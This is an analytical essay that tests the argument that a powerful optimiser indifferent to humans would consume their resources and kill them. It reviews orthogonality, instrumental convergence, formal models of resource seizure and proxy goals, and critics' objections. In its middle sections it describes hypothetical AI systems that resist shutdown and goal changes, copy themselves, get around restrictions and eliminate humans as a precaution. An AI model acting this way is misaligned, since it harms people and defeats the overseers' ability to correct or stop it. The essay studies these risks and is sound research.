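# Would strong optimisation for an arbitrary goal eliminate humans?

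## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

According to the argument, a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose goal took no account of people would rearrange the matter and energy within its reach to serve that goal as well as possible. That matter includes human bodies, farmland and a breathable atmosphere, which are arranged in ways that suit human purposes but could serve the system's goal better if used differently. Proponents conclude that a strong enough optimiser would take this matter, and that humans would die even if the system had no hostility towards them.

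Set out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A system optimises its surroundings very strongly.
2. Its goal gives no weight to humans.
3. More resources always serve that goal better.
4. The resources that humans occupy or depend on are worth more to the system than they cost to take.
5. Nothing can stop the system.

Conclusion: the system takes those resources, and humans die.

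Proponents usually state only two or three of these premises. The last two are connected, because human resistance is one of the drawbacks of taking what humans have, and under premise 5 that drawback is negligible.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to create as many paperclips as possible. A maximiser always picks the option it expects to score highest by its goal, and no number of paperclips would be enough for this one.

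### Optimisation

To optimise, in the sense of premise 1, is to steer the world towards states that rank high by some goal. In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure of how strongly a process does this. If the world could be in N states, and n of them rank at least as high by the goal as the state the process produced, then the strength of the optimisation is log₂(N/n) bits. The smaller the fraction n/N, the harder the target was to hit by chance. Twenty bits means hitting a target that makes up about one in a million of the possible states. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways of arranging those atoms would give a vehicle, so producing a working car takes very strong optimisation.

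A paperclip maximiser ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain. A living human is a very rare arrangement of atoms, and a process that pushes matter towards a different rare arrangement has no tendency to preserve humans.

The definition alone does not establish the conclusion. The designers of the Corolla hit an extremely small target and left nearly all the matter in the world where it was. A high figure in bits means that the result is improbable, but it doesn't measure how much of the world had to change to produce it, which depends on premise 3.

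### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It answers a common first reaction to the paperclip maximiser, which is that nothing so clever could have so stupid a goal. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point of the graph. He allowed some weak exceptions, such as a very unintelligent system whose memory is too small to hold a complicated goal.

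Much depends on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Even if we call this man irrational, he could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what makes a paperclip maximiser dangerous.

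The more serious objection comes from ethics. If there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would be motivated to act on them, then a very intelligent mind might see that making paperclips at everyone's expense is wrong and decide against it. Bostrom gave several replies. On David Hume's view, beliefs never motivate without a desire, so moral knowledge alone would not change what the mind does. Someone who rejects Hume's view can still accept that a strong enough standing desire would override the motivation from a moral belief. An agent could also plan flawlessly but lack some other ability needed to grasp moral facts fully.

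These replies are good, but the orthogonality thesis they defend is only about which agents are possible. Bostrom said in a note that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system any particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. Orthogonality therefore shows that premise 2 could be true of a very intelligent machine, but not how likely it is to be true of a machine that somebody builds. On that question, Bostrom thought a goal such as counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than human-like values.

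### Instrumental convergence

Premise 3 rests on a second thesis, instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means because those means help with almost any goal. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to avoid destruction, even though its goal doesn't include its own survival, because it expects there would be fewer paperclips without it.

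Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, tests the claim about resources on four very different goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, and building a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies. Pressing the button takes almost no resources, but fortresses and energy stores would raise the probability that it stays pressed from, say, 0.999 to 0.9999, and a maximiser takes any such gain. The entry also gives a sufficient condition for a goal to call for every available joule of energy. Write E[U | π] for the agent's expected score from a plan π. If for every plan π there is another plan π′ that uses one joule more and has E[U | π′] > E[U | π], then the agent never does best by leaving available energy unused.

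It is easy to misread the thesis as a statement about what is merely useful. In Arbital's example, a traveller could reach San Francisco by paying one seller $20,000 for a ticket, and this beats staying at home, but another seller asks $400. A strategy counts as convergent only if it beats the alternatives for most goals. The same test applies to the hope that a paperclip maximiser would trade with people and respect their property. Trade might well yield more paperclips than doing nothing. The maximiser compares it with taking the land, the factories and the people's own atoms and turning them into something better at making paperclips. This comparison is premise 4, and a mathematical model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which MIRI's *New paper* summarises, gives it a formal version. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit organisation where Soares works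 and which has supported Yudkowsky's research.)

Both Arbital and Bostrom hedged the thesis more than popular retellings do. It describes a default across possible goals, with exceptions. An agent would take only what its task needed if the task fit inside a limited region and period and its goal also penalised large effects on the world, but Arbital notes that somebody has to design such an agent on purpose. Bostrom added that an agent that can't easily reach and convert new resources may find expansion not worth the effort, and that the presence of other agents of similar power complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understood. So premise 3, as a claim about what the system will do, depends on very advanced technology and on the lack of rivals that premise 5 assumes.

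### How the argument developed

The oldest version of the story involves mathematics instead of paperclips. Someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and the machine turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on it. Writers generally credit Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but the evidence is second-hand. The wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. In a passage reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, one of his doctoral students recalled a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that turning the resources of the universe into computers could likewise be a subgoal for a machine with some other task. Minsky did not find the danger pressing,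 and he expected people to test such a machine thoroughly before they used it.

The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He used it to illustrate a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence might have and would resist any attempt to change. In his scenario, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The paper is also an early, explicit source for premise 5. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well be "unrivalled", able to bring about almost any outcome it aimed for and to block anyone who tried to interfere.

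The scenario gave no general reason to expect the same behaviour from other goals. Omohundro (2007) supplied one in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves, protecting their goals from modification, and acquiring resources. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot. He wrote that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. A follow-up, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use extra money to buy chess books and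 hire tutors. Bostrom later objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, pointing out that most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

In the same year, Yudkowsky (2008) published a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that contains the argument's best-known sentence. He wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". In the chapter's scenario, an AI acquires molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, perhaps within a week of first being able to design proteins for the purpose. It can then rework all the matter in the solar system before people have time to respond. Yudkowsky said this would be fatal unless the AI specifically considered the effects on living things when choosing what to do. This is a demanding form of premise 2, because the absence of ill will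 would not protect people.

Bostrom's 2012 paper combined the orthogonality and convergence theses into one argument. A footnote explains that humans would matter to a machine that calculates pi because they might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. By the time Häggström published *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), the two theses had a joint name and scholars were examining them for weaknesses.

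Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, restated the argument in reply to people who accepted that an AI might take over but thought it would then leave humanity alone. Most of his post defends premise 4. He and Yudkowsky later published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title's claim is stronger than the post's, because it is true only if the systems people actually build have goals that fail to protect humans.

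### Three ways for humans to die

Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms suggests that the system takes people apart for their material. This is one way humans could be eliminated, and Soares thinks it is enough. Some object that the Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe. Soares replies that an indifferent system can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and that it will harvest the biosphere as long as doing so yields more energy than it uses.

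In a second route, the system kills people by destroying what they need to live, even if it has no use for their atoms. If it encloses the Sun in collectors to capture its light (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm), the Earth freezes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, thought it both more likely and more important that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate as a by-product, long before anyone enclosed the Sun. The system could keep people alive, for example by growing more slowly or leaving a gap in the collectors, but if it is indifferent to them, it has no reason of its own to do so.

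In the remaining route, a goal ignores humans but still gives a score to what stands in the places where they live, so the value of resources doesn't matter. A paperclip maximiser that counted only paperclips on the Earth's surface would clear the cities to make room, however little the rubble was worth. Christiano's example was a system whose goal was to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded from their model that powerful agents will leave humans alone only if the agents' goals place value on the state of the regions humans occupy. This condition is far from sufficient, since the goal may favour a state with no people in it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns from the task of making humans smile and ends up with a goal that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Such a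 goal is in a way about something human, but pursuing it would be as deadly as maximising paperclips.

Soares also argues that, apart from any use of matter or space, killing humans would be a precaution, because survivors might build a rival superintelligence.

### An "if", and what follows from it

Soares wrote his post about an AI that is "truly indifferent" to humanity, and when readers objected that a real system might care about people slightly, he replied that they had changed the subject. He acknowledged that his point "is not enough to carry the argument that we'll likely all die from AI", which also requires that AI systems will in fact be indifferent. Soares believes they will be, and thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the alignment problem outright, but he did not argue for this there. Anyone who cites the post as a case that extinction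 is likely has misread it, because he argues only for what would happen if an AI were indifferent.

Even the conditional claim requires more than a goal that is indifferent to humans. As one commenter observed, a system whose goal places no value on humans for their own sake can still have reasons to keep them, such as trade, scientific interest, or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would spare humanity if doing so led to more paperclips. Soares answers that a sufficiently capable system could rearrange humans' atoms into a better trading partner, which restates premise 4.

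Extinction is also different from loss of control. In an AI takeover, systems acting against their developers' intentions hold effectively all power, but humans could survive. For example, a machine could take every other star and leave people a habitat on Earth. Soares granted that humanity might get a small future like this, on a single converted asteroid or in a zoo kept by aliens, but said it mattered little compared with losing everything else the universe could have held. The commenter who raised trade and scientific interest also objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. The commenter added that it would be deceptive to tell people they will almost certainly die if that is false.

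Part of the disagreement is over what counts as survival. Soares counts it as killing people if the system replaces them with optimised imitations, built to suit whatever weak preference it has for human-like things.

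## Does the conclusion follow in a mathematical model?

Several researchers have rewritten the argument's premises as the assumptions of a mathematical model, which lets them check whether the conclusion follows and which assumptions it depends on. The model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) matches the argument most closely. The paper is partly a reply to critics such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

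### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ, and an agent chooses an action aᵢ for it. A rule Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ) then gives the region's next state. This rule does not depend on the other regions, so what happens in one region does not directly change another.

The regions affect each other only through the agent's pool of resources. At each step the agent divides as much of the pool as it likes among the regions, and the share it gives to a region determines which actions it can take there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and any returned or new resources go back into the pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the word "resources" broadly, so a technique or a machine counts if having it makes new actions possible. The model can also represent space travel, since the agent can be unable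 to act in a distant region until it has obtained and used the resources the journey requires.

When the agent has finished, it scores the universe by adding up its scores for the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is a maximiser, meaning it follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, so that the region adds the same amount to the total whatever its state. Premise 2 of the argument, that the goal gives no weight to humans, becomes the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the region where humans live.

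An indifferent agent gains nothing directly by changing the human region, so its only possible reason to act there is to obtain resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action "null" if it yields no new resources, and their theorems concern when the agent will take non-null actions. The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns everything it uses and at some point yields something extra. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Their example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. The formal definition is a little stricter than this example, because it requires every step to return what went into it.

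### Three theorems

Theorem 1 is about an agent that is indifferent to region i and has a cheap lunch available there. If the lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves unused in other regions, then there is an optimal strategy that takes resources from region i. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original optimal strategy. Since the lunch returns whatever it borrows, the agent can still do everything it was going to do elsewhere. Region i contributes the same score as before, so the total is unchanged and the new strategy is also optimal. The result is weak because taking the resources might not improve the agent's score, even though it would not lower it.

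Theorem 2 adds a use for the resources. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without anything from region i. Suppose there is a better plan b for those regions, with U(b) > u, and a cheap lunch in region i can supply the extra resources that b needs. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from region i. The proof compares two totals. Write uᵢ for the constant score of region i. Plan b and the cheap lunch together score U(b) + uᵢ, and any strategy e that takes nothing from region i scores at most u + uᵢ. Therefore

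U(b) + uᵢ > u + uᵢ ≥ U(e),

and e is not optimal.

Theorem 3 drops the assumption of indifference. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the agent's scores for the best and worst states of region i. If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ, every optimal strategy still takes resources from region i. The proof is the same, except that it allows for the worst case, in which taking the resources moves the region from its best state to its worst. Even then, the agent loses only Δuᵢ and gains more than that elsewhere.

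Theorem 3 therefore gives how much an agent would have to care about the human region before that care might protect humans. The theorem applies unless Δuᵢ ≥ U(b) − u, meaning that the most the agent could lose by ruining the region is at least as large as what it could gain elsewhere from the region's resources. Suppose an agent can score 100 without the human region's resources and 103 with them. If the difference between flourishing and ruin in the human region is worth 2 points to the agent, it takes the resources. If the difference is worth 5 points, the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent takes them.

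The 100 points available elsewhere don't affect this comparison, which is how Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler. Abundance elsewhere protects a region only if it leaves the agent with no further use for what the region contains.

All three theorems show only that the agent takes at least one action in the region that yields new resources. Building a single solar farm in an empty desert would be enough. Human deaths follow only if the agent keeps taking resources until people can no longer live there, and the paper relies on an example for this step.

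### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. The agent's score is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by that region's weight wᵢ, summed over all regions. Burning a bit uses no energy, so any region with unburned bits offers a free lunch.

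The following example does not come from the paper. The human region is 1010 with weight 0, and the goal region is 0000 with weight 1. If the agent burns all four human bits, it has enough energy to turn the goal region into 1111, which scores 4. If it leaves the human region alone, its only fuel is the goal region, so the best it can do is burn two goal bits and set the other two to 1, which scores 2. In the notation of Theorem 2, u = 2 and U(b) = 4. The agent burns the whole human region because it needs all four bits to score 4.

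Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the general version. Suppose the agent cares about every region except the human one, and at least m bits in the regions it cares about start as 0. Then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the human region, or all but one.

Now give the human region a positive weight w and keep everything else the same. The agent's best plan depends on the size of w:

| Weight w of the human region | Human region at the end | Goal region at the end | Score |
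|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1X1X | three 1s, one X | 3 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 1111 | one 1, three Xs | 4w + 1 |

The threshold at ½ agrees with Theorem 3. The human region's score can range from 0 to 4w, so Δu = 4w, and the condition 4 > 2 + 4w holds exactly when w is below ½. The agent does not leave the human region as 1010 in any row of the table. When w is above 1, it uses its energy to fill the human region with 1s, which benefits the people living there only if they wanted 1s.

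The paper's proof depends on the human region being the only one that the agent doesn't care about. If the human weight is 0 again and we add another region with weight 0, 1111, which could stand for a lifeless planet, the agent can burn the planet's four bits, set the goal region to 1111 and score 4 without changing the human region. (This extension is not in the paper either.) Burning the human bits as well would not raise the score. By Theorem 1, some optimal strategies burn them anyway, but others spare them, and the model does not specify which optimal strategy the agent picks.

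If the goal region has eight 0s instead of four, the planet no longer supplies enough energy. The agent scores 8 if it also burns the human bits. If it spares them, it has to burn part of the goal region and scores 6. The agent therefore has reason to burn the human bits only if its goal can still use more resources after it has used everything it can get elsewhere. A paperclip maximiser's goal meets this condition by definition. Premise 3 is the assumption that goals in general meet it, and the Bit Universe gives no independent reason to believe that.

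### What the theorems take for granted

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found the argument obvious. The theorems are still useful because they show that the reasoning is valid and make clear which assumptions it depends on.

The model assumes Premise 4, that the agent gains more resources than it uses up in taking them, by assuming that a "cheap lunch" exists. The theorems start from this premise, so they can't support it. The paper argues for it separately, on the grounds that humans have found it easy to extract a surplus from the Earth. The model also assumes Premise 5, since nobody in the Bit Universe resists and the agent knows exactly what each of its actions will do.

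In the model, regions affect each other only through the pool of resources, so an agent that takes nothing from the Earth leaves it unharmed. This simplification makes the agent look safer than it would be, because an agent could freeze the Earth by surrounding the Sun with collectors. The model can represent that case only if we treat the Earth and the Sun as a single region.

The model also simplifies by assuming an unrealistically capable agent, since an agent that literally maximised its expected score would have to be more or less omniscient. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates a maximiser would very probably strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how. They accept that the model can't show when a more limited system would start to behave this way.

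The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He accepts Theorems 1 and 2 but finds it unsurprising that agents destroy things they care little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. He would find it surprising if someone proved that agents which do care about humanity would still make trades ruinous to it. Theorem 3 is a step towards such a proof, but it applies only when the agent cares little about humanity compared with what it gains from the trade, and the model gives no reason to expect this. Thorstad points out that designers could choose a large weight for the human region, and resources would then flow into it from elsewhere.

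The table above shows a problem with this suggestion. A large weight makes the agent fill the human region with whatever its scoring rule favours, which helps people only if the rule matches what they value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a match is unlikely, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's preferences are independent of them. Thorstad is right that no theorem in the paper supports this claim, which concerns how hard it is to convey human values to a machine. The Bit Universe does not model that difficulty.

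He also lists changes that would make the agent less willing to sacrifice one region for another, such as limits on its scores, aversion to risk, and moral rules it may not break. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves name two ways to avoid the danger: not building powerful maximisers at all, or giving such maximisers goals with the right incentives towards humans. Their theorems apply to an agent that adds up scores without limit, and both sides can accept them while disagreeing about whether anyone will build such an agent.

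In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals, the second is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power, and the third and strongest is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the terms of Theorem 3, he has a large Δu for the people he would be robbing. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the leading theorems establish the strongest claim. Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar but milder conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals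 but doubts that it predicts much.

### Proxy goals

The Bit Universe agent has a goal that is unrelated to people. Developers are more likely to aim for something people want but leave part of it out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mistake. A state of its world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people value. Human utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0 and each sᵢ is at or above a floor bᵢ. The constraint function C also rises with every attribute, so when C(s) = 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

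The human gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) a proxy goal that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually maximises the proxy score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the state of the world settles at a final point, every neglected attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to raise a proxy attribute, and get a higher proxy score. They note that this need not be a bad outcome for the human. Whether it is bad depends on how much the neglected attributes mattered.

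The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the proxy. The numbers below follow one path the system could take, with a starting point and a floor of 0 added for illustration.

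| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | Human utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises utility, as the designers hoped, because revenue and engagement start very low and the system can increase them with little loss of diversity and well-being. Utility peaks when the proxy score is at about 71 per cent of its maximum, and falls below its starting value only after the score passes 99 per cent. In this last stretch, the system gains 0.14 points of proxy score and removes all the remaining diversity and well-being.

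A drop from 16 to 14.1 is not catastrophic, but Theorem 2 in the paper gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. Then, for any such proxy, any u and any neglected attribute, optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or lower if the attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, if this is true for every proxy and every u, the sets are compact.

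The proof of the first part starts from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score, which exists because the set of acceptable states is compact. From that state, the robot can raise its score by lowering the neglected attribute a little and raising a proxy attribute a little. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state, so the states with the highest proxy scores all lie outside the acceptable set, and a robot that optimises completely has to leave it.

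In a model with two attributes, the loss from optimising only one depends on how low the other can fall. Let s₁ + s₂ be at most 10, and let U = (1 − 2^(−s₁)) + (1 − 2^(−s₂)), so each unit of an attribute matters more when there is less of it. At (5, 5), utility is about 1.9. A robot that maximises s₁ alone will push s₂ to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, utility ends at about 1. If it is −5, utility ends at about −30, and if it is −10, at about −1,022. Unlimited loss requires a neglected attribute that can fall without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell count the recommendation system as an example of their Theorem 2, but its constraint on squares keeps every attribute between −10 and 10, so the loss there is limited.

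Theorem 1 is more relevant to human extinction, because the number of living people has a floor of zero. If human survival is one of the neglected attributes and keeping people alive uses any of the budget, a robot that settles on a final state leaves nobody alive. This happens even if its goal includes other things people value, so the goal need not be as strange as making paperclips. As in the Bit Universe, the result requires that the robot's demand for resources never runs out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this by letting the proxy score rise without end in each of its attributes and making every attribute compete for the same budget. The proof would fail if the robot could reach the top of its proxy score while people went on living.

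They also show how to prevent the loss. If the robot holds every neglected attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. In the recommendation example, this would protect diversity and well-being but leave no budget for improving anything else, so utility would stay at 16. It is also difficult in practice to make a system avoid side effects on many things that nobody has specified.

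The other remedy is for the human to keep revising the proxy, each time choosing the attributes where a little more of the budget adds the most utility. In the example, the human should start with revenue and engagement, then switch the system off at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four attributes are equally valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these revisions improve utility if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with human reactions, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If the system may waste resources, the only strategy guaranteed to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Premise 5, that nothing can stop the system, rules out this remedy.

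### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites more recent mathematical results in which strong optimisation turns a small mismatch between the intended and actual goals into a serious failure.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) gave the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" to the claim that almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version, and it means that for almost every goal there is some amount of optimisation beyond which pursuing that goal kills everyone. The amount can differ between goals, and it could always be more than any real system will ever achieve. A person could therefore accept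 the weak version and still think that AI poses no risk of extinction.

Making the argument quantitative would require knowing how much optimisation is dangerous and how this depends on the goal. In the recommendation system above, a small example, further optimisation along that path becomes harmful at 71 per cent of the maximum proxy score, and the result becomes worse than doing nothing at 99 per cent. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system acting in the real world, and a forecast of extinction would need something like them.

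Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would have to contain for us to use it to assess the usual argument for the law. They take no position on whether the law is true. They give the example of someone who argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. We can't assess that argument with a model in which the Moon stands still, however good the model is in other ways.

The usual argument for the law has four steps: any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect; an imperfect goal gives a system reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources; enough of this would kill people; and restrictions fail against a powerful enough system. Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition from each step and add a general condition that the model's designers must have at least tried to make it reasonably accurate.

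Their paper does not grade the two models described above. The assessment below applies the paper's conditions to the Bit Universe and to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of attributes.

| Condition | Bit Universe | Attribute model |
|---|---|---|
| Its designers tried to represent reality reasonably accurately | Doubtful: they call it a toy model | Partly: it represents real design errors very abstractly |
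| The things people care about are not basic elements of the model | No: the human region is a single labelled unit | No: well-being, for example, is a single number |
| Almost everything can change or come apart | Yes, apart from the agent itself | Partly: the attributes can fall, but they have no parts |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | Yes, if XXXX in the human region represents it | Only if human survival is one of the attributes |
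| The agent has some way around restrictions | No | No |

The second row matters most for the dispute between Thorstad and the Bit Universe paper. The first step of the argument is that "a living, flourishing human" is hard to define exactly in terms of physics in the real world. In the Bit Universe, a designer could protect humans with one line of code that penalised any change to the human region. In the attribute model, the designer could list all L attributes if the model did not assume that J is less than L. Neither model can therefore show whether specifying human values is hard.

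The last row covers four ways around a restriction, and a model must include at least one. The agent might work through people, companies or other powerful processes that react to what it does. It might also copy itself, tamper with a restriction that is physically part of its surroundings, or use some feature of the world that its designer didn't know about. The agent in the Bit Universe is alone and outside its world, under rules that its designer wrote down completely. The interactive version of the attribute model includes a human who responds to the robot, but the robot cannot manipulate that human.

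The theorems can still be correct despite these gaps. The models help us assess the middle step of the argument, that a system able to use what people depend on will take it. We learn almost nothing from them about how hard it is to specify values or whether restrictions would fail.

### Is the claim beyond testing?

It may be impossible to fill the gaps in a model and still prove theorems about it. Kovarik and colleagues add that a rigorous result requires a model in which an outstanding team of experts could find nearly the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best. Both models above meet this condition, which is why they have theorems. But each of the other conditions makes a model more complicated. The real world satisfies all of those and is far too complicated to solve. None of the many simpler examples that Kovarik and colleagues use to show that the conditions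 are independent is simple enough to solve either.

Experiments have a different drawback, since testing the claim directly would mean building increasingly powerful AI and, if the danger is real, encountering it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude only that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods. Their five conditions are necessary for an informative model but may not be sufficient. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts that links to the paper, describes some of its central notions as only informally defined and offers them as a research agenda.

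If they are right, the lack of a rigorous proof is poor evidence that AI is safe, because we would lack one whether or not the danger was real. For the same reason, it is no evidence of danger either, so people who believe in the danger have to support it in some other way.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers little of the evidence its title leads readers to expect. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the question, but their charge of unfalsifiability fits the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law well. If a system pursues a badly specified goal and nobody dies, a defender of the law can always say that the system didn't optimise hard enough. No observation could refute the law, so it can't on its own justify a prediction about any actual system. Kovarik and colleagues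 accept this last point, since they say that the law implies extinction only if arbitrarily powerful optimisation is achievable.

The charge is weaker against quantitative versions, which can turn out to be false. The recommendation example, for instance, refutes the claim that every proxy does harm by the time it reaches half its maximum score, because utility is still rising at that point. Gao and colleagues, whom Kovarik and colleagues cite, measured how strongly Goodhart's law affects one machine-learning system. Experiments are still possible in an environment too complicated for proofs.

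Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into smaller ones that can be studied separately in manageable models. This seems better than treating the whole subject as beyond study. Researchers can test whether training gives systems proxy goals, how strongly those systems pursue them, and whether they get around restrictions, without first building anything that could kill everyone. Extinction itself would remain hard to model. One commenter on the forum version of *Extinction Risks from AI* thought it an odd outcome to study, because it depends on questions such as whether aliens would pay for human minds. Whether a system would take what humans need is easier to investigate. The most important missing quantity for that question is the gain U(b) − u from Theorem 3, which depends on how much energy and matter the Earth can provide.

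## How much would an optimiser gain from the matter and energy that humans need?

The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth catches, and nobody lives on the other planets, so many people who hear the argument point out that a powerful system could take almost everything and leave people where they are. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed that an indifferent maximiser that can still use more resources will take the Earth's if taking them yields more than it uses up, however much lies elsewhere.

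*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, by Yudkowsky, answered the "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible and often raise the objection. Yudkowsky noted that the French businessman Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, but nobody concludes that Arnault will send them $77. That sum is the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as the sunlight reaching the Earth is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily spare the money, but his wealth gives him no reason to want to.

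This argument answers the objection for a system that gives humans no weight. By the same argument, though, the gain is less than a billionth of the resources the system would take in, and a system that cared about people even slightly might give that up. The actual size of the gain therefore matters, as does the technology the system would need to collect it.

### The Earth's share

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At the Earth's distance, d = 1.50 × 10¹¹ metres, its light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R = 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share of the light is therefore

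πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

Keeping people alive would take far less energy than keeping the Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, which Yudkowsky points out is a small fraction of the sunlight falling on the Earth. The fraction is about five millionths, but this includes only the energy in food, and plants waste most of the light they receive. If crops turned 1 per cent of the light into food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, still only about one part in 2,000 of the Earth's sunlight.

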